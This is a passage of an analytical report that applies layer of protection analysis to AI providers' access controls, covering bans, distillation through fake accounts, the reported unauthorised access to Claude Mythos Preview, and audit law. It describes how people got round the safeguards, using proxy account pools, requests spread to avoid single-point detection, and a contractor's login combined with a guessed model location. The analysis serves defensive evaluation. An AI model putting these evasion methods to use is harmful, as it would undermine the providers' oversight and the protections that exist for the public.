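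In LOPA terms, the ban in Mali was mitigative at best, because the harmful product already existed. A clearer success came in June 2026, when Anthropic banned a commercial surveillance vendor that was still testing its platform. Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had used the later stages, such as breaking into phones, on real targets. A ban at that point can be preventive if the vendor doesn't carry on under another name.

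### How often banned users return

No provider seems to publish the share of banned users who come back, and there is little research on this for AI services, so the available evidence consists of individual cases. After the chikungunya request, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that sold hidden access to virologists. The operator had access again within days and within weeks was developing the platform through new subscriptions under fresh identities, and the research continued. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about a propaganda campaign in Kenya also concerned users who had returned to OpenAI's service.

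Such cases can't show what share of banned users return, because threat reports leave out a teenager who gives up after losing an account but probably include a professional who returns five times.

We can work out how much the rate of return after a ban would matter without knowing the rate. The earlier formula treats a ban as the end of the campaign. Suppose instead that a campaign needs 40 days of access, progress carries over to the next account, and the attacker returns after each ban with probability *ρ*. If each account lasts ten days, the attacker needs four accounts and must return three times, so the chance of finishing is *ρ*³.

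| Days before each ban | Returns needed | Chance of finishing if *ρ* = 0.7 | Chance of finishing if *ρ* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.001 | 0.38 |

Although the provider in this example catches every account, its PFD is below 0.1 only against the less persistent attacker, and only if it bans accounts within about five days. Against an attacker who nearly always returns, even a ban every two days doesn't bring the PFD below 0.1. It would help to close replacement accounts faster than the first one, and Anthropic says this is why it builds detectors around the habits of operators it has banned. For an attacker with a ready supply of accounts from a proxy network, *ρ* is close to 1.

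A provider could measure *ρ* by following everyone it bans in a given month and counting those who reappear. This count would miss the returning users it doesn't recognise, so the provider would need to correct for them. If it counts 200 returns among 1,000 banned people and recognises 40% of returning users, the true number is about 500. It could estimate the recognition rate by having testers get themselves banned and sign up again.

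### Wrongful bans and where to set the threshold

The simplest way to ban misusers sooner is to act on weaker evidence, but this also closes more accounts that belong to honest users. Anthropic's figures allow only a rough estimate of how often that happens. It reversed 0.4% of its bans in the first half of 2026, or about 42,000. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number of mistaken bans would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, because honest users have more reason to appeal than someone who has lost one of many fake accounts.

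The rise in reversals from 3% to 11% of appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that reviewers became more lenient, or that more people appealed after failing an ID check they could later complete. A reversal can itself be a mistake, since a persuasive attacker may get an account back.

An angry article in the Chinese technology press, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), took the figures as proof that appeals are nearly pointless. It argued that most people who appeal are heavy users who depend on Claude for work. That may be true, but it doesn't make the bans mistaken under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a programmer there can lose an appeal without having done anything dangerous.

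OpenAI said that a fault on 5 June 2026 had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", but did not say how many. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) recorded the incident as lasting two hours and 42 minutes.

The lockout seems to have lasted longer for some users. In the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user described what looks like the same incident and said they had appealed immediately and received an automatic refusal. OpenAI later restored the accounts of people who hadn't appealed, but support staff reportedly said they couldn't override a refusal. Someone replying in another thread, *Account Deactivated*, confirmed the fault and told users who were still locked out to open a support ticket. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, users complained of a second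 wave of deactivations on 25 and 26 June. One guessed from the timing that OpenAI's abuse detection had a fault.

Process engineers call a needless emergency shutdown a spurious trip. They try to avoid them partly because staff who have seen too many are tempted to bypass the safety system. A provider that mistakenly locks out paying customers will feel similar pressure to loosen its detectors.

The trade-off is steep because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 plan something dangerous, and it can ban people after either one or three suspicious requests. With invented detection rates, the results might be:

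| Ban after | Dangerous users banned | Honest users banned |
|---|---|---|
| One suspicious request | 900 | 10,000 |
| Three suspicious requests | 600 | 100 |

The stricter rule catches 300 more dangerous users but also bans 9,900 more honest ones, or 33 honest users for each additional dangerous one. That may be acceptable if the danger is a biological weapon, but it is hard to justify for spam. A provider can reasonably use a different threshold for each kind of misuse, but would then have to measure the failure rate of each threshold separately.

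Pausing an account during an investigation harms honest users less than banning it outright. Anthropic already puts some organisations on hold for unusual activity and lets their members request a review. In the earlier example, the provider noticed a campaign after three days on average but needed another seven to investigate and close the accounts. If it paused the accounts as soon as it noticed the campaign, the average response time would fall from ten days to three, and the chance that a 12-day campaign finishes before the provider acts would fall from 30% to about 2%. An honest user would lose access for a week instead of permanently.

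## Reported failures of access controls

A provider's ban totals and threat reports cover misuse that it caught. News reports, official warnings and some of the providers' own notices describe people who got past the access controls, sometimes for weeks or months. These accounts help to explain how a control fails and how long it takes anyone to notice. They can't supply a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because they leave out the attempts that the control stopped. The expected number of failures is

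attempts × PFD

so a single failure fits a PFD of 0.5 with two attempts just as well as a PFD of 0.0001 with 10,000. The public also hears only about failures that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

A single case can still settle other questions in LOPA. If one action defeated two safeguards, the analyst shouldn't credit them separately. If someone got in by an unchecked route, the control doesn't cover that route.

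### Distillation through fake accounts

*Distillation* means training a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic doesn't let competitors distill Claude without permission. It also doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused Alibaba of the same thing in a letter to two US senators, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

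| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Other details from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in step |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of different types |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Anthropic noticed while the campaign was still running |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 accounts, from 22 April to 5 June |

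Alibaba had no comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. For the February cases, Anthropic based its accusations on network addresses, details attached to the requests, and sometimes reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It didn't publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

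The regional restriction failed because the companies bought access from commercial proxy services, which run many accounts and resell access to them. One service managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Limits on individual accounts wouldn't have helped much either. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account, or about 26 a day if every account had lasted all 45 days. A programmer could easily exceed that in an ordinary working day. Some accounts were presumably busier, because not all of them were open the whole time. But with this many accounts, an operator can keep each one well within normal use.

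The controls were not independent of one another. A steady supply of fake accounts defeated the regional restriction, the bans and any per-account limits together, which makes this a common-cause failure.

More expensive accounts would have made little difference to Alibaba. At the US average of $0.26 per phone verification, 25,000 accounts would cost $6,500 if every purchase works. If getting each account past an ID check cost $50, an invented price, the total would be $1.25 million. That might deter a small start-up, but Alibaba could easily afford it.

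#### Programmes for students, researchers and start-ups

Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most commonly exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes. It announced stricter verification for all three. Programmes like these often offer discounts or free credit, which makes a fake account more valuable. They also serve people who have trouble proving much about themselves, since a start-up may be only a few months old and a student may have only a university email address. Requiring more evidence excludes some of the people the programmes are meant for.

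Security research is the most worrying of the three, because some researchers get a model that refuses fewer requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether safeguards were relaxed for any of the fraudulent accounts.

Alibaba's campaign began two months after Anthropic announced these changes, and it used 25,000 accounts, about as many as the three earlier campaigns combined. Evidently, a well-funded buyer could still get that many accounts. The stricter checks may still have helped, since these accounts may have come from elsewhere, and there might have been more of them without the checks.

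#### How long detection took

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but didn't say when the campaign began. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The Alibaba letter is dated 10 June, seven weeks after the first exchanges, so detection took at most that long.

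Distillation is slower than a network break-in, which should favour the defender. Closing every account in the campaign after one week would have stopped most of Alibaba's 45 days of collection. But it is hard to recognise which accounts belong together. Shared payment methods helped in DeepSeek's case, and in Moonshot's case some request details matched the public profiles of senior staff, but a more careful operator might not leave such clues.

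Some distillation efforts are also too small for this kind of detection to catch. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a university team that used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. Collecting that many would take eight accounts at the February campaigns' average of about 670 exchanges per account.

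### The US advisory and the Chinese response

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint warning about these campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the warning. The agencies named the four companies that Anthropic had accused, and added StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024.

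The agencies listed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as targets, along with Anthropic's. According to Just Security, OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February and presumably closed the accounts it had found. The agencies write in the advisory that Moonshot also trained a model on data from Claude Fable 5, which was still one of Anthropic's newest models in June. If the agencies are right, being caught and publicly accused did not keep Moonshot off Anthropic's models for long.

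The agencies say companies spread their requests across the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, and aggregators that hide who is sending a request. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying the companies did this "to avoid single-point detection". If a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

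The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. It also notes that the advisory is part of a wider White House policy against distillation, so the advisory isn't a neutral technical report.

Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. Earlier in the year, the embassy had said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. At talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according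 to a US official quoted by AsiaOne.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The same official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. In a LOPA, this dispute affects the size of the consequence but not how often the access controls failed.

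Chinese military researchers have used answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. This is closer to the harm that a regional restriction is meant to prevent. It doesn't show that the researchers had accounts, though, because they could have used answers that somebody else had collected, which an access control can't prevent.

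#### A rough limit on the missing denominator

Nobody has published how many companies tried to distil American models and failed, but there can't have been very many large ones, so a rough estimate is possible. This estimate counts a major AI company's whole campaign as one attempt, which succeeds if the company gets large numbers of answers from any US provider. The agencies name six successes. A PFD of 0.1 against such companies would mean that about 60 tried and 54 failed. China has many small AI developers, but it is hard to believe that 60 had the money and staff for campaigns on this scale. If 12 tried, the PFD would be 0.5.

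The controls therefore shouldn't count as protection against this class of attacker. The estimate doesn't apply to lone novices, who are far more numerous and mostly unrecorded.

#### Giving suspects worse answers

The agencies recommend that providers watch for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately, and compare timing and behaviour across groups of accounts. They also suggest quietly giving worse answers to suspected distillers, while telling legitimate safety researchers about any such change. In LOPA terms, giving worse answers is a mitigative measure because it reduces the value of what an attacker who already has access can take.

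The Next Web objects that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers without their knowledge. Secretly degrading answers would also be difficult to audit, because customers who don't know about it can't appeal, and appeals are one of the few signs a provider has that its detector makes mistakes.

### Whether resellers make the same checks

A customer can buy access to a model without dealing with its developer. Cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Microsoft's sell access to models with the developer's agreement, and aggregators offer many companies' models through one connection. The proxy services in the distillation cases resell accounts in violation of the developer's rules. The US agencies call them "transfer stations" and describe a grey market in which access costs a fraction of the official price.

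An unauthorised proxy has no reason to apply the developer's checks, because it sells a way around them. It is less clear whether authorised cloud platforms check customers as strictly as the developer does, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish a comparison. Anthropic reported that the proxy networks spread their traffic over its own API and third-party cloud platforms, so fraudulent customers got through on both, but it gave no breakdown that would show which is weaker.

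A provider could work out from its records which sales channels have the highest rates of fraudulent accounts, if it compares fraudulent accounts with all accounts. Suppose cloud platforms bring in 10% of new accounts but 20% of the fraudulent ones, and direct sales bring in the rest. A new account from a cloud platform is then 2.25 times as likely to be fraudulent as one from direct sales. This ratio isn't a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because it leaves out rejected applicants, but the provider could use it to decide where to send covert testers first.

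OpenAI avoids the problem for one of its restricted models, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In its troubleshooting guide for the Daybreak programme, OpenAI says that the model isn't generally available through cloud platforms, and that customers who need it there should talk to their account team. With fewer access routes, OpenAI has fewer checks to keep equally strict. But doing the same with a general-purpose model would lose sales, since many businesses prefer to buy through a cloud platform they already use.

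Intermediaries also make monitoring harder. If an aggregator removes the details that identify its users, the developer sees one customer making many requests and can't tell which come from a hospital and which from a distiller. The low prices probably also attract people with no bad intentions, such as programmers in countries where they can't buy Claude directly. Their requests make the distillers' requests harder to detect, and banning a shared account cuts off both groups.

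Each developer and platform sees only its own part of a campaign, so the agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share what they find. SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established way to do this, and that the advisory doesn't name an organiser or describe legal protection for participants. In its June letter, Anthropic asked the government to clarify competition law so that American AI companies could share more information about distillation.

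Until somebody tests a reseller's checks, an analyst should enter a PFD of 1 for any model that the reseller offers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor's environment

Proxy services have to buy accounts, but in April 2026 outsiders reportedly gained access to one of the most tightly restricted models without being customers.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but didn't release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that selected organisations could use it to look for weaknesses in their own products through an initiative called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) counts 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 other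 organisations.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The story relied on one unnamed person and on documentation that Bloomberg had seen. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed much less than that:

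| Question | Bloomberg's account | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use the model? | Yes, regularly since 7 April | It was investigating a report "claiming unauthorized access" |
| How did they get in? | Partly through a member who worked for a contractor, and partly by guessing the model's location | The report concerned a third-party vendor's environment |
| Did the access spread? | | No evidence that it went beyond that environment or affected core systems |
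| What did they use it for? | Not for cybersecurity | |

The demonstration makes the claim of access fairly credible, since someone without access would struggle to fake it in front of a reporter. The claim that the group's purpose was harmless is harder to verify. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes it to Bloomberg's source, and someone who wanted to protect the group would have said the same.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the outcome of its investigation. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* described the investigation as ongoing and the full scope of the access as unclear. The vendor's name wasn't public either. Readers still don't know whether the contractor's employee broke a rule, whether the vendor had set up its system badly, or when the access ended.

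If Bloomberg's account is right, two attributes failed. Access security failed because a contractor's login and a good guess were enough to reach the model. Coverage of all routes failed because Anthropic's vetting of Glasswing partners didn't apply to people who worked for one of its suppliers. However careful that vetting was, it had a PFD of 1 on this route. IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) notes that the group used ordinary, well-known techniques, so exploiting the weakness didn't require a state-backed team.

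According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, the group had apparently had access to the model for two weeks when Bloomberg reported it, and still had access at that point. Anthropic hasn't said whether it had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. Two weeks is more than a hundred times as long as the three-hour break-in described in Anthropic's September threat report. Under layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the layer failed even though no harm followed, just as a relief valve that sticks during a harmless test has failed.

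#### More organisations, more chances of a leak

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen. Thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and each new partner made a leak more likely. His reasoning is easy to put into numbers. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of leaking access, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is

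1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that by June Anthropic was adding another 150 groups, for a total of about 200, which would raise the chance to 87%. The 1% is invented, and the count should include contractors as well as partners, since the reported leak came through a contractor.

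The report is evidence that a route existed, but not that anyone else found it. It therefore doesn't support Lindner's further inference that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department imposed a much blunter restriction by barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then switched both models off worldwide. It presumably had no quick way to establish every user's nationality. Switching a model off requires no identity checks, but it also blocks every honest user. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

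### The fault in Daybreak verification

Access controls can fail without an outside attack. By August 2026 OpenAI had found a technical fault in the process that verifies individuals for Daybreak Blue, the tier that relaxes some safeguards for security work. It corrected the fault and removed access from the affected accounts. "This was our error," it wrote on its help page, and it told people it had emailed about the fault to apply again. OpenAI would judge the new applications by its current requirements and didn't promise approval.

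Three users described their experience in a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). The first lost access without any email or warning after more than a month in the programme. Support staff said the fault had affected a limited number of users and told this person to reapply. The new application failed, and support then said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. A second user lost access on 19 August and found that the system now listed them as ineligible.

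OpenAI hasn't said whether the fault let in anyone who didn't qualify. Two explanations fit what is public:

- The process approved some people without completing every check. OpenAI then had to withdraw those approvals, and some people failed when they went through the full process. Safety engineers call this a dangerous failure, because the safeguard doesn't act when it should.
- The process handled qualified people's records wrongly, and OpenAI needed them to verify again. Those who failed the second time may have met stricter requirements or a false rejection. This would be closer to a spurious trip.

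The forum reports don't show whether a user whose second application failed was unqualified or was an honest researcher whom the check wrongly rejected. People who got their access back without trouble also had less reason to post.

Management of change is the attribute most clearly in doubt. OpenAI doesn't say whether an earlier change caused the fault. But when it corrected the fault, at least one approved user got no notice, and support staff first sent that person to a form that rejected them. A security team could have lost access to its tools in the same way during an investigation.

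Detection time is also unknown, because OpenAI hasn't said when the fault began. The first user had been approved for more than a month, so if the fault occurred during that approval, it went unnoticed for at least that long.

A software fault differs from ordinary mistakes by reviewers because it can affect every applicant until somebody finds it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a check normally lets in a share *p* of impostors but lets in all of them while a fault is active. If the fault is active for a share *s* of the year, then

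average PFD = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

An undetected fault that lasts 30 days would raise a good check's average *p* for the year from 0.02 to 0.10, the value for the weakest check that normally earns credit. Covert tests that found no failures the month before would not have revealed the fault, because they were run before it began.

Plants deal with this by retesting a shut-off valve after every repair. An AI provider could similarly put its live process through a daily test, submitting a few applications that should fail and raising an alarm if one passes. Daily tests would cut the time such a fault stays hidden from a month to about a day, provided the test applications go through the same steps as real ones.

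## Audits, contracts and law

An outside examiner with access to OpenAI's records could probably find out when the fault in Daybreak verification began and whether it let in anyone who didn't qualify. This is why layer of protection analysis (LOPA) requires a credited safeguard to be auditable. An audit is more useful if the company loses something when the result is bad.

### What an examiner needs

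In practice, an outsider can audit an access control only if several conditions hold:

- There is a written standard that staff can fail to meet. "Reviewers assess applications carefully" is too vague. "Reviewers confirm the employer in a public register before approving anyone" is specific enough.
- The provider keeps records of approvals and rejections, including who decided and on what evidence.
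- The examiner can see those records and doesn't work for the people who run the control.
- Examinations recur, because staff, software and rules change.
- The examiner can report a failure, and somebody has the power to make the provider fix it.

Keeping records conflicts with privacy. If an ID company deletes a passport image after a few weeks, an examiner who arrives later can confirm that a check took place but can't judge whether the passport was forged. US banks have a similar problem, since federal rules let them keep a description of the document (its type, number, issuer and dates) instead of a copy.

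Examiners usually read a sample of files. If staff skipped a required step in 2% of approvals, the chance that a random sample of *n* files includes at least one such case is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 70% for 60 files and 95% for 150. That is cheap compared with a covert test, but it answers a different question. An impostor with a good forgery leaves a complete and tidy file, so the sample can show that staff follow the procedure without showing how many impostors get past it. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) still needs covert tests or something equivalent.

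### The long record of bank checks

Banks have worked under rules of this kind for decades. The US Bank Secrecy Act dates from 1970, and since 2003 American banks have had to identify new customers under a written programme. By 2024, a bank had to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, verify their identity, and keep the identifying details for five years after the account closed. It also needed a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing of its anti-money-laundering programme. The federal examiners' manual describes testing every 12 to 18 months as sound practice. The bank's own employees can do the testing if they don't run what they test and they report to the board. Government examiners then review the programme, including those tests.

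TD Bank had all of this, and its controls still failed for years. Its US business pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to break the rules on compliance programmes. According to the US Justice Department's announcement, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One network gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000. Five employees helped another network move about $39 million to Colombia.

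If launderers' transactions had been spread evenly across the total, the monitoring would have had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at least 0.92, even if it caught every case in the 8% it covered. The real figure could be lower if the bank monitored the riskiest kinds of payment, or higher if criminals had worked out which kinds it didn't monitor.

Federal regulators and internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the bank's monitoring, but management kept spending down and didn't fix it. The penalties came to about $3.09 billion, and regulators also capped the size of the US business and required independent monitors. These consequences came more than ten years after January 2014, when the period covered by the charges began. An auditor's finding of weakness therefore shouldn't raise anyone's confidence in a control until the auditor has confirmed the repair.

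### Whether the bank rules reduce crime

Critics doubt that the whole system achieves much. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that it affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered. Europol reported in 2017 that European authorities investigated only about 10% of the suspicious-transaction reports they received.

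But recovered money is a poor measure of prevention. The total leaves out criminals who never open an account because the bank would ask for a passport, and those who pay a launderer a higher fee. The rules also create records that investigators can use. The criminal investigation arm of the US tax agency reported that in more than four fifths of the cases it recommended for prosecution in 2020–2022, the main suspect appeared in a filing that the Bank Secrecy Act requires. That doesn't show that the filings started or even helped those cases, because banks file millions of reports on ordinary large cash payments.

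Levi, Reuter and Halliday reviewed the evidence in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) and found very little serious evaluation. They wrote that there were no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder, so nobody could tell what share the rules stop. Counts of account bans have the same limitation, because the total amount of misuse is unknown. Pol's figure also depends on an estimate of the total laundered, so it is less exact than it sounds.

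The bank record therefore doesn't provide a probability of failure on demand (PFD) that an AI provider could use. Banks faced legal duties, regular examinations and multibillion-dollar fines for decades, but nobody measured how often criminal customers got past their checks until academics began to pose as customers.

### What AI rules would make an auditor check

The rules for AI providers are much newer, and most of them concern the model more than its customers.

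#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can follow a Code of Practice or show compliance another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission says on its website that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant to only a few providers.

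In that chapter, the European Commission (2025) lists "limiting API access to vetted users" as an example of a safety measure. Signatories don't have to use it, but those that do must describe it in a report to the EU's AI Office, explain how it holds up against people trying to defeat it, and state its limitations. Signatories may express risk estimates in words such as "moderate", so they don't have to give a failure rate.

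Signatories must also have independent evaluators assess the model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises two exceptions: the model is already proven comparably safe, or the company can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators get access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This helps them find out what an attacker could do after gaining access, but because they receive the model directly, they don't test how often the sign-up process fails.

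The code is stronger on theft and break-ins. Signatories must name the kinds of attacker their security is meant to stop, including insiders, much as in a nuclear plant's threat statement. This requirement covers unauthorised access, so it could apply to a route like the contractor's environment in the Mythos Preview case, but it doesn't cover customers who lie on an application form.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate against external evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This removes one obstacle to outside testing, but only for evaluators who already have the provider's permission. Someone who applied for a vetted account under a false name would probably not be covered.

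#### California and New York

The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), part of SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier proposals in the same session included third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law doesn't require them. In the findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers gave transparency as their aim and wrote that safety would partly depend on developers "taking due care".

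New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers in both states must describe how they use third parties to assess their safeguards. The law firm calls this a self-described commitment, not a duty to have an audit.

These laws cover access controls if the developer includes them in its framework. A company that promised to verify every user of a biology model and then didn't would break its own framework and therefore the law. A company that promised only to "manage access appropriately" could comply much more easily. Developers therefore have an incentive to make vague promises, which are harder to audit.

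#### Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, and reports any important departures from the rules. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

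The Illinois audit meets most of the conditions for auditability, but what it covers depends largely on the developer. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that requires developers to have a framework and follow it. That section doesn't mention identity checks, trusted users or bans. If the framework describes vetting as a safeguard against biological weapons, the auditor has to check whether the company carries it out, but the auditor can leave vetting out if the framework doesn't mention it.

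The act's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit further. It covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack that a hacker directs step by step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although the cyber access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic exist largely because of such hackers. An Illinois auditor might examine the vetting for a biology model in detail and hardly look at the vetting for a cyber model.

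Reporting duties have a similar gap. Under the Illinois act, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) counts as a critical incident if it results in death or injury. If outsiders used a restricted model for two weeks without hurting anyone, as the Mythos Preview group reportedly did, that wouldn't meet the definition.

Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expect financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers to lack audit experience or independence. This should be less of a problem for access controls, because people who have tested banks' customer checks know how to do most of the work.

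#### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), including risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The article mentions no provision on identity checks or bans.

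On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are standards to audit against. As Stan (2026) describes them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

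Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's terms as "police yourselves". A company that ignored a bad audit would break a public promise to the president, but not a law. Breaking that promise may matter a good deal to a firm that wants government contracts.

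| Rules | Outside examination | Whether it has to include access controls |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Evaluators test the model; the AI Office receives a report | The report must describe any that the provider relies on; evaluators needn't test them |
| California SB 53 | None required | No |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Only if the developer's framework includes them |
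| White House accord | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Not named |

GPT-Rosalind could be an exception under both the accord and the Illinois act. OpenAI describes trusted access as its primary safeguard for the model, so an auditor who assessed the model's biological safeguards without examining how users are vetted would leave out the most important one.

#### What a violation costs

Under the Illinois act, a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million, and each later one at most $3 million. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every 11 minutes, and TD Bank's penalties were roughly a thousand times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. Under the act, a company may worry more about a published report with an embarrassing finding than about the fine. EU fines for providers of general-purpose models are a much stronger incentive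 because they can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026.

### The proposed rule for cloud providers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to run bank-style identity checks on foreign customers who rent computing power. The companies would have had to keep a written identification programme, certify it to the department every year, and make sure that their foreign resellers ran one too. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used maliciously.

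The department took comments until 29 April 2024 and hadn't issued a final rule when the administration changed in January 2025. The new president then revoked the 2023 order that was the legal basis for reporting AI training. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they rest on an order he had signed in January 2021. However, a proposed rule gets no credit in a LOPA until companies have to follow it.

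Even a final rule like this would not cover most of the scenarios here. It applies to customers who rent computers to run their own software, so it could hinder someone who wants to run a downloaded model without safeguards, but it wouldn't affect someone with an ordinary chatbot account. The part on resellers is the most useful for AI providers to copy, since the weakest sales channel determines how hard it is to get access.

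### Taking misusers to court

When a user breaks the terms of service, the provider's quickest remedy is to stop serving them. It can also sue for breach of contract, but it must then find the user and prove a loss. Identity checks help it find the user if they gave a real name.

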